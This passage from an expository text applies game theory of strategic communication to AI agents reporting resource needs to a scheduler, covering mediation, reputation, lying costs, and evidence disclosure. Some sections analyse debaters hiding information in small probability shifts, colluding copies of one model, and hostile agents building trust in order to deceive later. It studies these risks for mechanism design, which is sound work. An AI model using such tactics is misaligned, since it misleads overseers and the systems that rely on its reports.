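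When the possible states form a disc of radius 1, two senders whose biases point in different directions can support full revelation only if neither bias is longer than 1. A square can allow full revelation with larger biases because it has corners. On the cluster, both agents want more of both resources, so granting nothing after two answers that can't both be true hurts them both, however large their biases. But if one agent wants more of both resources by over half the cluster, and the other wants less of one of them, no fully revealing equilibrium exists, however small the second agent's bias. In general, full revelation is possible with arbitrarily large biases only if some state is the lowest possible in both bias directions.

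Even where a suitable response exists, it may be implausible. A scheduler that grants nothing because two reports differ in the third decimal place must believe that the job needs nothing. Ambrus and Takahashi therefore also consider equilibria in which nearly matching reports lead to nearly the same action as matching ones. If the state space is two-dimensional with a smooth edge, no fully revealing equilibrium has this property, however small the biases, unless they point in exactly the same direction. But under mild conditions, some equilibria with this property stay informative however large the biases become, as long as the biases are not exactly opposed.

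### Why noise can help a single sender

With one requester and a bias of 0.30, babbling is the only equilibrium of direct talk. Suppose the requester instead tells a mediator, here a neutral program, whether its need is above or below 0.133. If the need is below 0.133, the mediator recommends a grant of 0.30. If it is above, the mediator recommends 0.567 with probability 0.865 and 0.30 otherwise.

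The scheduler can ignore these recommendations but has no reason to, because each one equals the average need of the jobs that receive it. Only jobs that need more than 0.133 receive the recommendation of 0.567, and their average need is 0.567. The recommendation of 0.30 goes to small jobs and, by chance, to some larger ones, and their combined average need is 0.30. The requester has no reason to lie either. It wants its need plus 0.30, which is closer to 0.30 than to 0.567 exactly when its need is below 0.133.

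Without the random element, a requester that admitted to a small need would be granted only 0.067, so most requesters with small jobs would claim to have large ones. The random element mixes in some larger jobs, which raises the grant for admitting to a small need. The scheduler's expected loss falls from 0.083 under babbling to 0.070. If the scheduler let the requester set its own grant, it would lose b², or 0.090.

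No mediator can do better than 0.070. To see why, write V for the scheduler's expected loss and U(θ) for the expected payoff of a requester that has need θ and reports it honestly. The scheduler follows a recommendation only if it equals the average need behind it, so grants are right on average and the requester's expected loss is V + b². Because an honest report is already the requester's best, a slight increase in its need affects its payoff only directly:

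U′(θ) = 2(average grant at θ − θ − b)

Adding up these changes from a need of 0 and averaging over all needs gives an expected payoff of U(0) + 2V − b. This must equal −(V + b²), and therefore

V = (b(1 − b) − U(0))/3

Since payoffs here are never positive, V is at least b(1 − b)/3, which is 0.070 at b = 0.30. The mediator above reaches this bound because a requester that needs nothing receives exactly the 0.30 it wants.

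The formula also shows when a mediator would barely help. At b = 0.12, the best equilibrium of direct talk gives a requester with no need 0.13, almost what it wants, and the scheduler's loss is within 0.0001 of the bound. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) compares mediation with face-to-face talk of any length and finds that talk does as well only when the conflict of interest is low. It also finds that the best mediators both filter information and add noise to it.

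More rounds can replace some of this noise. Two agents can each send a random number at the same time and use the sum to determine how the conversation continues, so that neither controls the draw. But the scheduler then sees the draw, whereas a mediator can hide whether a recommendation of 0.30 reflects a small job or bad luck.

An unreliable channel can also hide the requester's original message. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, used the same uniform needs and squared losses and found that a little noise can improve welfare at almost every level of bias. Some level of noise does as well as the best possible mediator. Their channel sometimes replaces the message with a random draw from all possible messages. To reproduce the mediator's scheme, requesters with needs above 0.133 all send one particular message, meaning "high", and the rest send any of the others, meaning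 "low". A channel that replaces 13.5% of messages then turns the right share of "high" reports into "low" ones and almost never does the reverse. Both schemes fail if the scheduler can recover the original message, for example from a log.

### Competition between senders that commit in advance

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) studied a receiver that consults several AI models, none of which shares its interests. The major difference from cheap talk is that each provider commits to a conversation rule before the facts of the case are known. The rule specifies how the provider's model will continue any conversation. The receiver sees these rules and responds as well as it can. Collina and colleagues compare the commitment to deploying a model with fixed weights.

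The main condition is that some weighted average of the senders' payoffs comes close to the receiver's own. In symbols, there are non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and state θ

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, θ) + c − u(a, θ)| ≤ ε

where Uᵢ is sender i's payoff and u is the receiver's. The receiver's payoff then lies, up to a constant and an error of at most ε, in the *convex hull* of the senders' payoffs, meaning the set of all their weighted averages. In one example, a doctor consults models that all want good treatment but each favour one drug company's products. If every relevant company has a model, the distortions cancel in the average.

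The cluster's requester (bias +0.12) and power manager (bias −0.12) satisfy the condition exactly, because their payoffs average −(a − θ)² − 0.0144. Two agents that both want more can never satisfy it exactly. The processor and memory agents also fail it, even though they reveal the whole truth under Battaglini's construction.

Collina and colleagues prove three theorems:

- If a perfectly aligned model could lead the receiver to its best action, then in every equilibrium the receiver's expected payoff is within 2ε of what that model would provide.
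- The receiver can get a similar guarantee when an aligned model could teach it only the approximate value of each action. It must report its own beliefs honestly during the conversation and then choose with some randomness, favouring the actions that look better. The guarantee includes further error terms for the imprecise estimates and the random choice.
- If the receiver tests all the models and then uses only the one that serves it best, its payoff is within 2ε of what an aligned model would provide, with no further assumption about what such a model could teach it.

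The first and third proofs start from an equilibrium and suppose that one sender switches to the rule a perfectly aligned model would use. The receiver would then do at least as well as with that model, and the outcome would be the same whichever sender switched. No sender gains by switching in equilibrium, so the switch cannot raise the weighted average of the senders' payoffs. That average tracks the receiver's payoff to within ε, so the receiver in equilibrium can be at most 2ε worse off than with the perfectly aligned model.

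Commitment matters because it prevents a provider from slanting its model's answers case by case after learning the facts. With commitment, every equilibrium between the requester and the power manager gives the scheduler the payoff it would get with full information, whereas full revelation without commitment depended on the strange belief that the job needed 0.80. Collina and colleagues expect cheap-talk models without commitment to become more relevant as agents retain memory and change over time.

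The senders must also respond to one another. In a counterexample, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer advise a judge whose payoff is the sum of theirs. The defendant is guilty with probability 2/3, so the judge convicts by default. If each adviser ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, and the defence lawyer calls every innocent defendant and half of the guilty ones innocent. The judge's expected payoff is then 5/3, the same as with no advice, compared with 2 under full information.

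Collina and colleagues tested the convex-hull condition on three datasets. In the first test, a language model scored 1,000 moral scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. Its scores under one prompt represented the human's values, and its scores under 100 rewordings of that prompt represented the values of misaligned models. The best weighted combination had about 52% less squared error than the best single model. On MovieLens, where the target was average human film ratings, the reduction was 71% to 75%, depending on how they restricted the weights. A simple average did worse on MovieLens than the best single model. On OpinionQA, a set of answers to American opinion surveys, combinations of nine language models matched individual respondents better than the best single model.

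These tests support the premise that a combination can be closer to a person's values than any of its members. However, they measure average error, while the general form of the condition limits the largest error over all actions and states. In the ETHICS test, a language model also stood in for the human. In separate simulations with small payoff tables and up to six senders, the receiver's payoff in its worst equilibrium never fell below the theoretical bound.

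### Debate as the zero-sum case

In AI debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two systems argue before a judge, who names a winner. Each system's only goal is to win, so the game is *zero-sum*, meaning that whatever one gains, the other loses. Honesty should win, the argument goes, because a false claim gives the opponent something to expose, and refuting a lie is easier than sustaining one. This argument works only if the judge can follow the refutation.

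*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) examines a protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues that makes this argument precise for computations that are robust to small errors. One debater claims that a long computation probably gives the answer "yes" and reports a probability for each step. The opponent can dispute a step, and the judge then checks only that step. If the claim is correct, an honest debater wins at least two thirds of the time against any opponent.

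Holland and colleagues object that many different arguments can support the same correct verdict. A debater arguing that a bridge is unsafe can choose true evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance, although nobody asked about the cause. In the formal protocol, a debater can shift its reported probabilities by amounts too small to lose it the debate, and over many steps these shifts can reveal much about an unrelated matter. An opponent that cares only about the verdict gains nothing by objecting. Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent also challenge a persistent drift across many steps, which limits such shifts but gives the judge more work.

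### Collusion between similar models

In all these equilibria, no sender can gain by changing its strategy alone. But two agents built on the same model might change theirs together, without any payment or secret message, because each expects the other to reason as it does. Granting the lower of two figures does not prevent this, because both agents can add 0.12, and neither then has a reason to go back to the truth.

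Battaglini's construction is more resistant to collusion. If the processor and memory agents both inflated their answers by 0.225, the scheduler would grant an extra 0.075 of each resource, and both agents would gain because their losses would fall by nine tenths. But if the memory agent inflated by 0.225, the processor agent's best reply would be to inflate by only 0.18. The memory agent's best reply to that would be 0.144, and so on down to zero. Battaglini proves that with squared losses, honesty is the only equilibrium between the two senders once the receiver's rule is fixed. This protects the scheduler from agents that can talk beforehand but can still break their word, though not from agents that can bind themselves to an agreement or from copies that always inflate by the same amount.

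If the convex-hull condition holds exactly, any joint plan that leaves the receiver worse off than full information also lowers the weighted average of the senders' payoffs, so at least one sender loses by it. With similar models, the greater danger is that the condition fails because they share a bias. Collina and colleagues show that many imperfect models will probably satisfy the condition if their errors are independent and average zero. By their formula, with 100 combinations of action and state, 415 such models are enough to keep the error to at most 0.1 with 95% probability. Copies of one model do not count as independent, and no weighting removes a bias that all the models share. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues found an aversion to unwelcome honest answers in every model they tested, and this may be such a bias.

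Two debaters who each care only about winning cannot both gain by colluding on the verdict. If they share some other aim, the game is no longer zero-sum, and both may prefer to leave a slanted argument unchallenged. The drift check that Holland and colleagues propose would then fail, because it relies on the opponent to challenge such arguments.

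## Repeated dealings and agents for whom lying is costly

Agents on the same cluster usually meet more than once, and a requester that exaggerates today may find that the scheduler ignores it tomorrow. Suppose a lie gains the sender g once and costs it c in every later round. If δ is the weight the sender puts on the next round relative to the current one, the later costs add up to cδ + cδ² + …, and honesty pays when

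g ≤ cδ/(1 − δ)

With g = 10 and c = 1, δ must be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. The weight δ reflects both impatience and the chance that there is no next round. A perfectly patient sender would therefore need at least about a 91% chance of meeting the receiver again after each round.

A much lower δ is enough for the requester on the cluster. Suppose the scheduler learns each job's real need after the job has run, grants whatever the requester reports, and permanently ignores its reports after a false one. With b = 0.12, the requester gains at most b², or 0.0144, from a successful exaggeration. It then loses 0.0833 per round under babbling compared with honesty, so honesty holds if δ is at least 0.15. Even with b = 0.30, where babbling is the only equilibrium of a single round, a δ of 0.52 is enough for full revelation. The scheduler does not have to commit to anything, because each grant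 is its best response to what it believes at the time.

This arrangement can survive a known last round. With b = 0.12, the last round has two equilibria, and the agents can play the two-interval one if the requester has been honest so far and babble otherwise. The two-interval equilibrium is worth 0.048 more to the requester than babbling, so if δ is at least 0.30, the requester reports honestly in every round but the last. When b is 0.25 or more, babbling is the only equilibrium in the last round, whatever happened before. The requester then has no reason to be honest in the round before it either, and the same reasoning applies all the way back to the first round.

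### Reputations built in order to be spent

The scheduler may also not know whether the requester is friendly. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a receiver unsure of the sender's motives and able to judge them only by what the sender does. A sender becomes credible by repeatedly being accurate, which can sustain a long relationship without a binding contract. But a hostile sender can also report accurately in the early rounds and then use its reputation to deceive.

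A small example shows when a dishonest requester gains by waiting to lie. Suppose a job needs either none of the cluster or all of it, with equal probability. Nine requesters in ten are honest, and the tenth wants the scheduler's squared error to be as large as possible. A requester and the scheduler meet twice, and the scheduler learns after the first round whether the requester told the truth. Errors in the second round count x times as much as errors in the first.

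If the scheduler expects everyone to be honest in the first round, a hostile requester that lies at once causes an error of 1. The scheduler then ignores it and grants 0.50 in the second round, for a further error of 0.25x. If the hostile requester tells the truth first, the scheduler is still 90% confident in it, and a lie in the second round causes an error of 0.81x. The hostile requester therefore does better by waiting when x is greater than about 1.8, and lies at once if the rounds count equally (x = 1). When it waits, it behaves exactly like a friendly requester in the first round, so the scheduler can't use a clean record to distinguish them. An agent's good record on small jobs is therefore weak evidence about how it will report on a much larger one.

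### Why an honest adviser may lie

Sobel assumed that the friendly sender always tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, dropped this assumption and found that a concern for reputation can make even a friendly adviser lie. In his model the state is 0 or 1, and the adviser sees a signal that is right with probability γ. A good adviser shares the decision maker's preferences, while a bad one always wants the highest possible action. The adviser and the decision maker meet twice, and the decision maker observes the true state after each decision.

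In the second round, a good adviser reports its signal and a bad one always says 1. If the decision maker thinks the adviser is good with probability λ, it responds to the message 1 with the action

(1 − λ + λγ)/(2 − λ)

With γ = 0.9, this action is 0.63 for an adviser that is equally likely to be good or bad, and 0.90 for one that is certainly good. A good adviser therefore wants a good reputation so that its later advice has more effect.

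If first-round messages carry any information, a bad adviser must say 1 more often than a good one. Otherwise saying 1 would improve its reputation and get it the action it wants, so it would always say 1. Saying 1 therefore damages an adviser's reputation even if the state turns out to be 1, so a good adviser that has seen the signal 1 may say 0. If the second round matters enough to the good adviser, no informative equilibrium exists in the first round, and both sides lose information they wanted to share. On the cluster, an unbiased requester might understate a large job because exaggerating requesters also report large jobs.

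Morris distinguishes this loss from two benefits of reputation. Bad advisers slant their first-round advice less, and the decision maker learns something about which kind of adviser it has. The loss can be larger or smaller than these benefits, depending on the numbers. A scheduler that lowers its trust after every large request, even those that turn out to be correct, can therefore make honest agents less informative.

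### Quotas on reports

Linking many decisions can also encourage honesty without anyone building a reputation. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2005) proposed giving each agent a budget of reports. In its first example, two agents choose between two options. Each agent favours one option either weakly or strongly, and all four possible preferences are equally likely. If the agents disagree, the one with the stronger preference should win, but on a single decision both would claim to feel strongly. If they instead face many such decisions at once, each agent can be required to report each of the four preferences on exactly a quarter of them. An agent that claims a strong preference where it has a weak one then uses up a claim that it needs for a decision it does feel strongly about.

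On the cluster, suppose the requester submits four jobs together and must assign the figures 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 to them, using each once. Write rᵢ for the figure it assigns to job i. Its total payoff is

−Σ(rᵢ − θᵢ)² + 2bΣ(rᵢ − θᵢ) − 4b²

The figures always add up to 2, so the middle term does not depend on how the requester assigns them. Whatever its bias, the requester does best by minimising the first sum, which it does by ranking the jobs truthfully. The scheduler has no reason to depart from the figures, because they are the average needs of the smallest, second smallest, third smallest and largest of four random jobs.

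With K jobs, the scheduler's expected loss per job is 1/(6(K + 1)). For four jobs this is 0.033, slightly less than the 0.035 of the best single-report equilibrium at b = 0.12. For a hundred jobs it is 0.0017.

Jackson and Sonnenschein prove that quotas work in this way for any target rule that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other rule would make some agent better off on average without making another worse off. As the number of linked decisions grows, there is an equilibrium in which agents lie only as much as the quota forces them to, and every equilibrium gives them payoffs close to those of the target rule. The gain from colluding also vanishes, and the scheme needs no money. In their *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022) corrected a bound on the number of lies, but the theorem still holds and the fraction of lies still shrinks to zero.

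The quota must match the real distribution of needs, and the needs must be independent of each other. In a busy week when every job is large, a requester can still rank its jobs honestly, but the scheduler will grant too little to all of them. The jobs must be equally important to the requester, or it will give the largest figures to the ones it cares about most. The jobs must also be real, because a requester that can invent trivial jobs can use up its small figures on them.

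Quotas are also harder to apply when jobs arrive one at a time, since the requester must decide whether to use up part of its quota by reporting a large figure before it knows what later jobs will be. Even so, Guo and Hörner point out that when money is ruled out and goods cannot be stored, linking future allocations to current ones is the only way to elicit the truth. Computing time, for example, cannot be stored.

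### Whether AI agents have a reputation to lose

Agents can punish a liar later only if they can recognise it. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied what happens when people on the internet can replace their names for free. In their model, players repeatedly meet random partners and choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Everyone can see the history attached to each name.

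With permanent names, players can sustain full cooperation by defecting for one round against anyone who broke the rules in the previous round. Defecting gains a player 1 now but loses them 2 in the next round, so it isn't worthwhile if the player has at least an even chance of still being there. With free names, a defector can return as a newcomer. Full cooperation is then possible if everyone stops cooperating after a single defection, but one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for all. Friedman and Resnick prove that if there is a small chance of such mistakes, no equilibrium does much better than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment at first.

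On the cluster, the scheduler could ignore the first report from every new identity. The requester loses 0.0833 in a round of babbling, far more than the 0.0144 it could gain from a lie, so it does not benefit from lying and then returning under a new name if δ is at least 0.17. But honest newcomers lose the same amount. If most agents exist for a single task, nearly every report comes from a newcomer, so the scheduler ignores almost all of them.

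An entry fee would let the scheduler trust newcomers at once, but it would exclude agents with little to gain from the cluster. Friedman and Resnick prefer identifiers that each person can obtain only once per setting, with encryption to keep the person's real name private. For AI agents, such an identifier would have to belong to the owner or operator rather than to each agent, because an operator can start as many agents as it likes.

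The scheduler cannot punish past lies if its memory is reset or it cannot consult a shared record. A requester that forgets past rounds can still be honest if whatever shapes its reports takes later rounds into account. An operator may do this by rewriting prompts based on a month's results. Training that rewards each task separately ignores later rounds, so the agent's effective δ across tasks is close to zero, however good the scheduler's records are.

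Copies that share one record can make honesty easier to sustain. Suppose a single lie reduces the payoff of each of n copies by c in every later round. If the copies care about their joint payoff, the requirement becomes δ ≥ g/(g + nc). With g = 10, c = 1 and a hundred copies, the threshold falls from 0.91 to 0.09. But if all the copies lie in the same round, before the record can change, their joint gain is also a hundred times larger and the threshold returns to 0.91. Copies of one model might well do this. A copy that cares only about its own task would also ignore the losses its lie causes the others.

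The threat is also weaker when lies can go undetected. If the scheduler discovers a lie with probability q, the condition becomes g ≤ qcδ/(1 − δ). For the requester with b = 0.12, catching one lie in ten raises the necessary δ from 0.15 to 0.63, and catching one in a hundred raises it to 0.95. If the same requester can lie for ten rounds before the scheduler finds out, δ must be at least 0.83. The case for honesty through reputation is therefore strongest for long-lived operators whose agents make claims that events soon confirm or refute, and weak for short-lived agents reporting on things nobody will check.

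### Agents that pay a cost for lying

An agent with no future to protect may still be honest if training has given it a disposition against false statements. Economists represent such a disposition as a cost that grows with the size of the lie, and they use the same form for the effort of faking a report or an expected fine after an audit. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, add this cost to the requester's payoff. If the requester reports m and the scheduler infers a need of θ̂, the requester gets

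−(θ̂ − θ − b)² − k(m − θ)²

where k measures how strongly it dislikes lying.

Suppose that larger needs always lead to larger reports, so that the scheduler can work out the need from the report. Write m′ for the rate at which the report rises with the need. A slightly higher report then raises the inferred need at the rate 1/m′, which the requester values at 2b/m′, while the cost of lying rises at the rate 2k(m − θ). In equilibrium these are equal, which gives

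(m − θ) · m′ = b/k

A requester with no need tells the truth. As the need grows, the exaggeration rises towards b/k. If there is no upper limit on needs, the scheduler can work out the exact need from every report. With b = 0.12 and k = 1, most reports are about 0.12 too high. The requester would not gain by telling the truth, because the scheduler would subtract 0.12 from an accurate figure as well.

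An agent with a weaker aversion to lying tells larger lies, and the requester loses more from them. Once the exaggeration has levelled off, the requester loses b²/k on each report, so dividing k by ten multiplies the loss by ten.

In experiments by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, language models that announced the state plus their bias behaved roughly as this formula predicts for k = 1, but they may just have been asking for what they wanted. The scheduler also has to know b/k to decode the message, and a new prompt can change b/k.

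When some receivers are credulous, a sender may inflate its report even if lying carries no penalty. Kartik and colleagues consider a sender whose report reaches many receivers, a share of whom take it literally. The sender wants the average response to exceed the truth by b, so it inflates the report by b divided by that share. If b is 0.12 and a quarter of the receivers are credulous, it adds 0.48. The credulous receivers overshoot by 0.48, the others correct for the inflation, and the average response is exactly what the sender wants. The inflation grows as the credulous share shrinks, so an agent that takes reports at face value is misled most when few others do.

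### The top of the scale

A requester cannot claim to need more than the whole cluster, and this limit prevents full revelation. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* shows that under such a limit, requesters with smaller needs still reveal them through inflated figures, but requesters with high needs all make the same literal claim because they cannot exaggerate beyond the maximum. For the values of k in the table, which gives results for b = 0.12, they also send the same message, so the scheduler cannot tell them apart.

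| Cost of lying k | Needs the scheduler can work out exactly | Exaggeration just below the cutoff | Scheduler's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (cheap talk) | none | none defined | 0.0352 |
| 0.25 | below 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.0070 |
| 1 | below 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.0004 |
| 4 | below 0.95 | 0.03 | less than 0.0001 |

With k = 1, every requester that needs more than about 0.83 claims 1, and the scheduler grants all of them 0.92. Even with a moderate cost of lying, the scheduler does better by listening to the requester than by letting it set its own grant, which would give the scheduler a loss of 0.0144. At b = 0.30, where cheap talk conveys no information, reports become informative as soon as k exceeds 0.05.

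The weak point is where requests are largest. A scheduler could partly avoid the problem by using a reporting scale that extends well beyond any real need, to give requesters room to exaggerate by different amounts. This works only if the agent's aversion to lying keeps growing with the size of the lie.

### Penalising falsehood or penalising deception

An agent might instead be averse to misleading people. Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026), in *Truth and Deception*, compare this aversion with an aversion to lying when language itself is imperfect. Suppose a form asks for a job's peak memory use, which reflects its real need only roughly. The literally correct entry is θ + x, where x is the gap between what the form measures and what the job needs. The sender knows both numbers, reports r, and leaves the receiver with an estimate P of the need. In the simplest case its payoff is

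P − (k/2)(r − θ − x)² − (d/2)(P − θ)²

The sender wants P to be high, but it loses k if it departs from the literal entry and loses d if it leaves the receiver with a wrong belief.

If θ and x are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1, the formulas give the need a variance of 1 when there is no report.

| Weight on lying k | Weight on deception d | Average exaggeration | Variance left after the report |
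|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.91 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 9.10 | 0.01 |

A higher cost of lying brings reports closer to the literal entry, but also makes them carry more of the form's error. A higher cost of deception leads the sender to remove this error, so the receiver learns more. The reports are also more inflated, but the receiver expects the inflation and subtracts it.

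The last two rows are equally informative, but the sender's expected penalties are about 0.9 in the first and 4.2 in the second. As k approaches zero with d fixed, the receiver learns everything the sender knows, while the sender's exaggeration and penalties grow without limit. Bertomeu and Cheynel expect that a sender in this position would refuse to communicate if it could. In their model, the penalties for almost full revelation are lowest when the cost of deception is very high and the cost of lying is moderate, here k = 1.

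Training that rewards only literal accuracy could therefore produce an agent that fills in the form correctly even when it knows the entry will mislead. Penalising deception is harder, because someone has to find out what the receiver came to believe. Bertomeu and Cheynel also consider an extra penalty for reports that are both false and misleading. Combined with a high penalty for deception, it can keep reports almost fully revealing while making the sender's expected penalties very small, because the sender is then penalised little for an inflated report that the receiver interprets correctly.

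## When claims can be backed by evidence

Reputation encourages honesty only if agents expect future interactions, and agents are averse to lying only if training has made them so. But when a requester can prove what it says, a scheduler can believe it even if the two will never meet again and the requester has no aversion to lying.

Suppose the cluster signs a record of every job it runs, and each new job repeats an old one, so the old record shows exactly what the new job needs. The requester can withhold this record but not forge it.

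### How silence unravels

The requester again wants 0.12 more than its job needs. The scheduler starts by granting 0.50, the average need, to any requester that attaches no record. A requester that attaches its record receives exactly its need, 0.12 less than it wants. If its job needs more than 0.50, it attaches the record, because staying silent would leave it even further short. If its job needs less than 0.26, it also attaches the record, because 0.50 would exceed what it wants by more than 0.12. Only requesters with needs between 0.26 and 0.50 stay silent.

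Those needs average 0.38, so a scheduler that notices the pattern lowers the grant for silence to 0.38. The silent requesters are now those with needs between 0.14 and 0.38, which average 0.26. The next two grants are 0.14 and 0.07, and after that each grant is half the one before. This process is called *unravelling*. It ends when the scheduler grants nothing for silence and every requester with any need attaches its record.

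No other grant for silence is stable. For any grant a above 0, the requesters that gain from silence have needs between a − 2b and a. Their average need is below a, so the scheduler would be granting too much. The argument holds for any positive b, so with records the scheduler still learns every requester's need at b = 0.30, where cheap talk conveys nothing.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows that the proof also works when evidence can be vague. In its example, a seller knows how many apples are in a box that holds up to 100, and can print any true statement on the label or leave the box unlabelled. A buyer should take "at least six" to mean exactly six, because a seller with seven apples would have gained by printing "at least seven". By the same reasoning, the buyer should assume that an unlabelled box is empty. The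 seller therefore does best to state the exact number. Grossman chose a hard case for honesty, a monopolist that sells to each customer only once. An AI agent that exists for a single task is in much the same position.

Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) gives a shorter proof for a salesman who always wants the buyer to buy more. The salesman can always disclose everything, so he will report something else only if it leaves the buyer with at least as high an estimate of quality. The buyer's estimates are therefore never too low. A rational buyer's estimates are also right on average, so they can never be too high either, and must match full disclosure in every case. The proof assumes that the buyer acts on whatever evidence arrives. Milgrom notes that without this assumption, babbling is also an equilibrium.

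A promise to pay if a claim turns out to be false can sometimes replace evidence. Grossman also considered sellers that cannot cheaply prove quality but whose failures are easy to observe. Such a seller can offer a warranty, and buyers will infer poor quality if it offers less than full cover. Similarly, an agent that cannot prove its code works could offer to pay for failures, if its owner can pay.

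Unravelling assumes that disclosure is free, the receiver knows that the evidence exists, nobody can forge it, and the receiver knows which way the sender wants to push its estimate. The receiver must also be able to respond to small differences in the evidence. If forgery is possible but takes effort, the model in which lying lowers the sender's payoff applies instead.

### Records that may not exist

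A requester with a new kind of job has no record and cannot prove that it has none. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers are reluctant to release forecasts that would move the share price without affecting future earnings. In his model, investors cannot tell a manager with bad news from one with no news.

Take a sender that wants the receiver's estimate to be as high as possible. The state is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the sender has evidence of it with probability q. Let T be the receiver's estimate after silence. A sender with evidence shows it if the state is above T and hides it otherwise. The silent senders are then a mixture. A share 1 − q of all senders have no evidence, and their states average 1/2. A further share qT are hiding evidence, and their states average T/2. The estimate must equal the average for the whole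 group:

T = [(1 − q)/2 + qT²/2] / [(1 − q) + qT]

The solution is

T = √(1 − q) / (1 + √(1 − q))

| Chance that evidence exists | Estimate after silence | Senders that stay silent | Share of silent senders hiding evidence | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 71% | 29% | 0.057 |
| 0.9 | 0.240 | 32% | 68% | 0.019 |
| 0.99 | 0.091 | 10% | 90% | 0.003 |
| 1 | 0 | none | none | 0 |

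When evidence exists half the time, a sender that could prove a state of 0.1 hides the proof and gets an estimate of 0.414. Senders with no evidence get the same estimate, even though their states average 0.50. Smith proves in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* that for any continuous prior there is exactly one threshold below which senders hide their evidence, and that it lies below the prior mean.

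A requester with b = 0.12 hides less because it does not want the largest possible grant. If half of the records exist, the scheduler grants 0.47 after silence, and only requesters with needs between 0.23 and 0.47 hide their records. Those with smaller needs would receive too much if they hid theirs.

The scheduler can fix this by learning which jobs have a record, without seeing more records. If the cluster keeps its own index of past jobs, a requester can no longer withhold a record by claiming that its job is new, and unravelling starts again.

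### Proof that costs something

A record may also be expensive to produce, or may reveal things its owner wants to keep private. In Verrecchia's 1983 model, a manager pays a fixed cost c to disclose. In Smith's simplified version, a sender at the threshold T is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, because T − c equals the average state of silent senders. If all states from 0 to 1 are equally likely, that average is T/2, so T = 2c. If c is 0.1, senders with states above 0.2 disclose, and the receiver takes silence to mean an average state of 0.1. If c is 0.5 or more, nobody discloses.

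Some silent senders would prefer that the receiver knew their state. A sender with a state of 0.15 would rather the estimate were 0.15 than 0.1, but proving its state would cost more than it would gain. Smith also points out that disclosure never raises the average estimate, which always equals the average state. Senders as a group therefore gain nothing by paying to disclose. With c = 0.1, four in five senders disclose, at an average cost of 0.08 across all senders. A sender that did not yet know its state would therefore rather commit never to disclose.

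For AI agents, the main drawback of providing evidence may be a loss of privacy, since a record that proves how much memory a job needs may also show what the job does. They may be able to reduce this risk by releasing a record only to a counterpart that has committed to limits on how it uses the record.

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, treat missing evidence and costly evidence as versions of one problem, in which only the sender knows its cost of disclosure. If the cost is either zero or infinite, the result is Dye's model, and if it is the same for everyone, Verrecchia's. They also show that unravelling can happen even when disclosure has a positive cost, contrary to a common belief. If very bad states are common enough, silence looks so bad that every sender discloses despite the cost. When they fitted their model to companies' earnings forecasts, they found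 costs that were high on average and varied widely. Many of those forecasts contained bad news, which the standard models cannot explain.

*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that when disclosure is costly, consulting a second sender can leave the receiver worse off, because each sender may disclose less when it expects the other to disclose.

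### Showing the best part of a long record

An agent with a long history can also choose which parts of it to show. Milgrom considered a buyer who can take in only k of a salesman's N pieces of data. In equilibrium, the salesman shows the k most favourable pieces, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one shown.

Suppose a requester has records of ten past jobs, whose needs are independent and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The scheduler wants to know the average need but has time to read only three records. The requester shows the three with the largest needs, which on average are 0.91, 0.82 and 0.73. A scheduler that averages these gets 0.82. A scheduler that knows it was shown the three largest assumes that the other seven lie between 0 and 0.73, with an average of 0.36, so it estimates an average of 0.50 for all ten. This estimate is right on average,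 but the scheduler still knows little about those seven jobs.

This correction requires the scheduler to know there are ten records. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) examines senders that can cut off the early part of a long record and cannot prove they have nothing more. In equilibrium, these senders sometimes send messages that look worse than others they could have sent.

### Yes-or-no decisions

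Unravelling also requires that slightly better evidence gets the sender a slightly better response. This may not be true when the receiver chooses from a short list of actions, a case Titova and Zhang (2025) study in *Persuasion with Verifiable Information*. AI agents often face such receivers, for example when they ask for permission to use a tool.

*Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which sellers may withhold information they could prove. A product's quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and a buyer will pay for it only if the expected quality is at least 3/4. Under full disclosure, a quarter of products sell. But suppose every seller whose product has a quality above 1/2 proves only that. These products average exactly 3/4, so the buyer accepts them all. A seller whose product has a quality of 0.9 has no reason to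 prove more, because it already makes the sale.

When the buyer has more actions to choose from, the selection can be stranger. Suppose the buyer can also buy the product without an add-on, which it does if the expected quality is between 1/2 and 3/4, and the seller earns half as much from this as from selling both. In the seller's best equilibrium, sellers with qualities between 1/4 and 5/16 send the same message as those above 11/16. The average quality in this group is 3/4, which is high enough for the buyer to buy the add-on too. Sellers with qualities between 5/16 and 11/16 sell only the basic product, so they earn less than some sellers with worse products. They cannot send the other group's message because it would be false for them.

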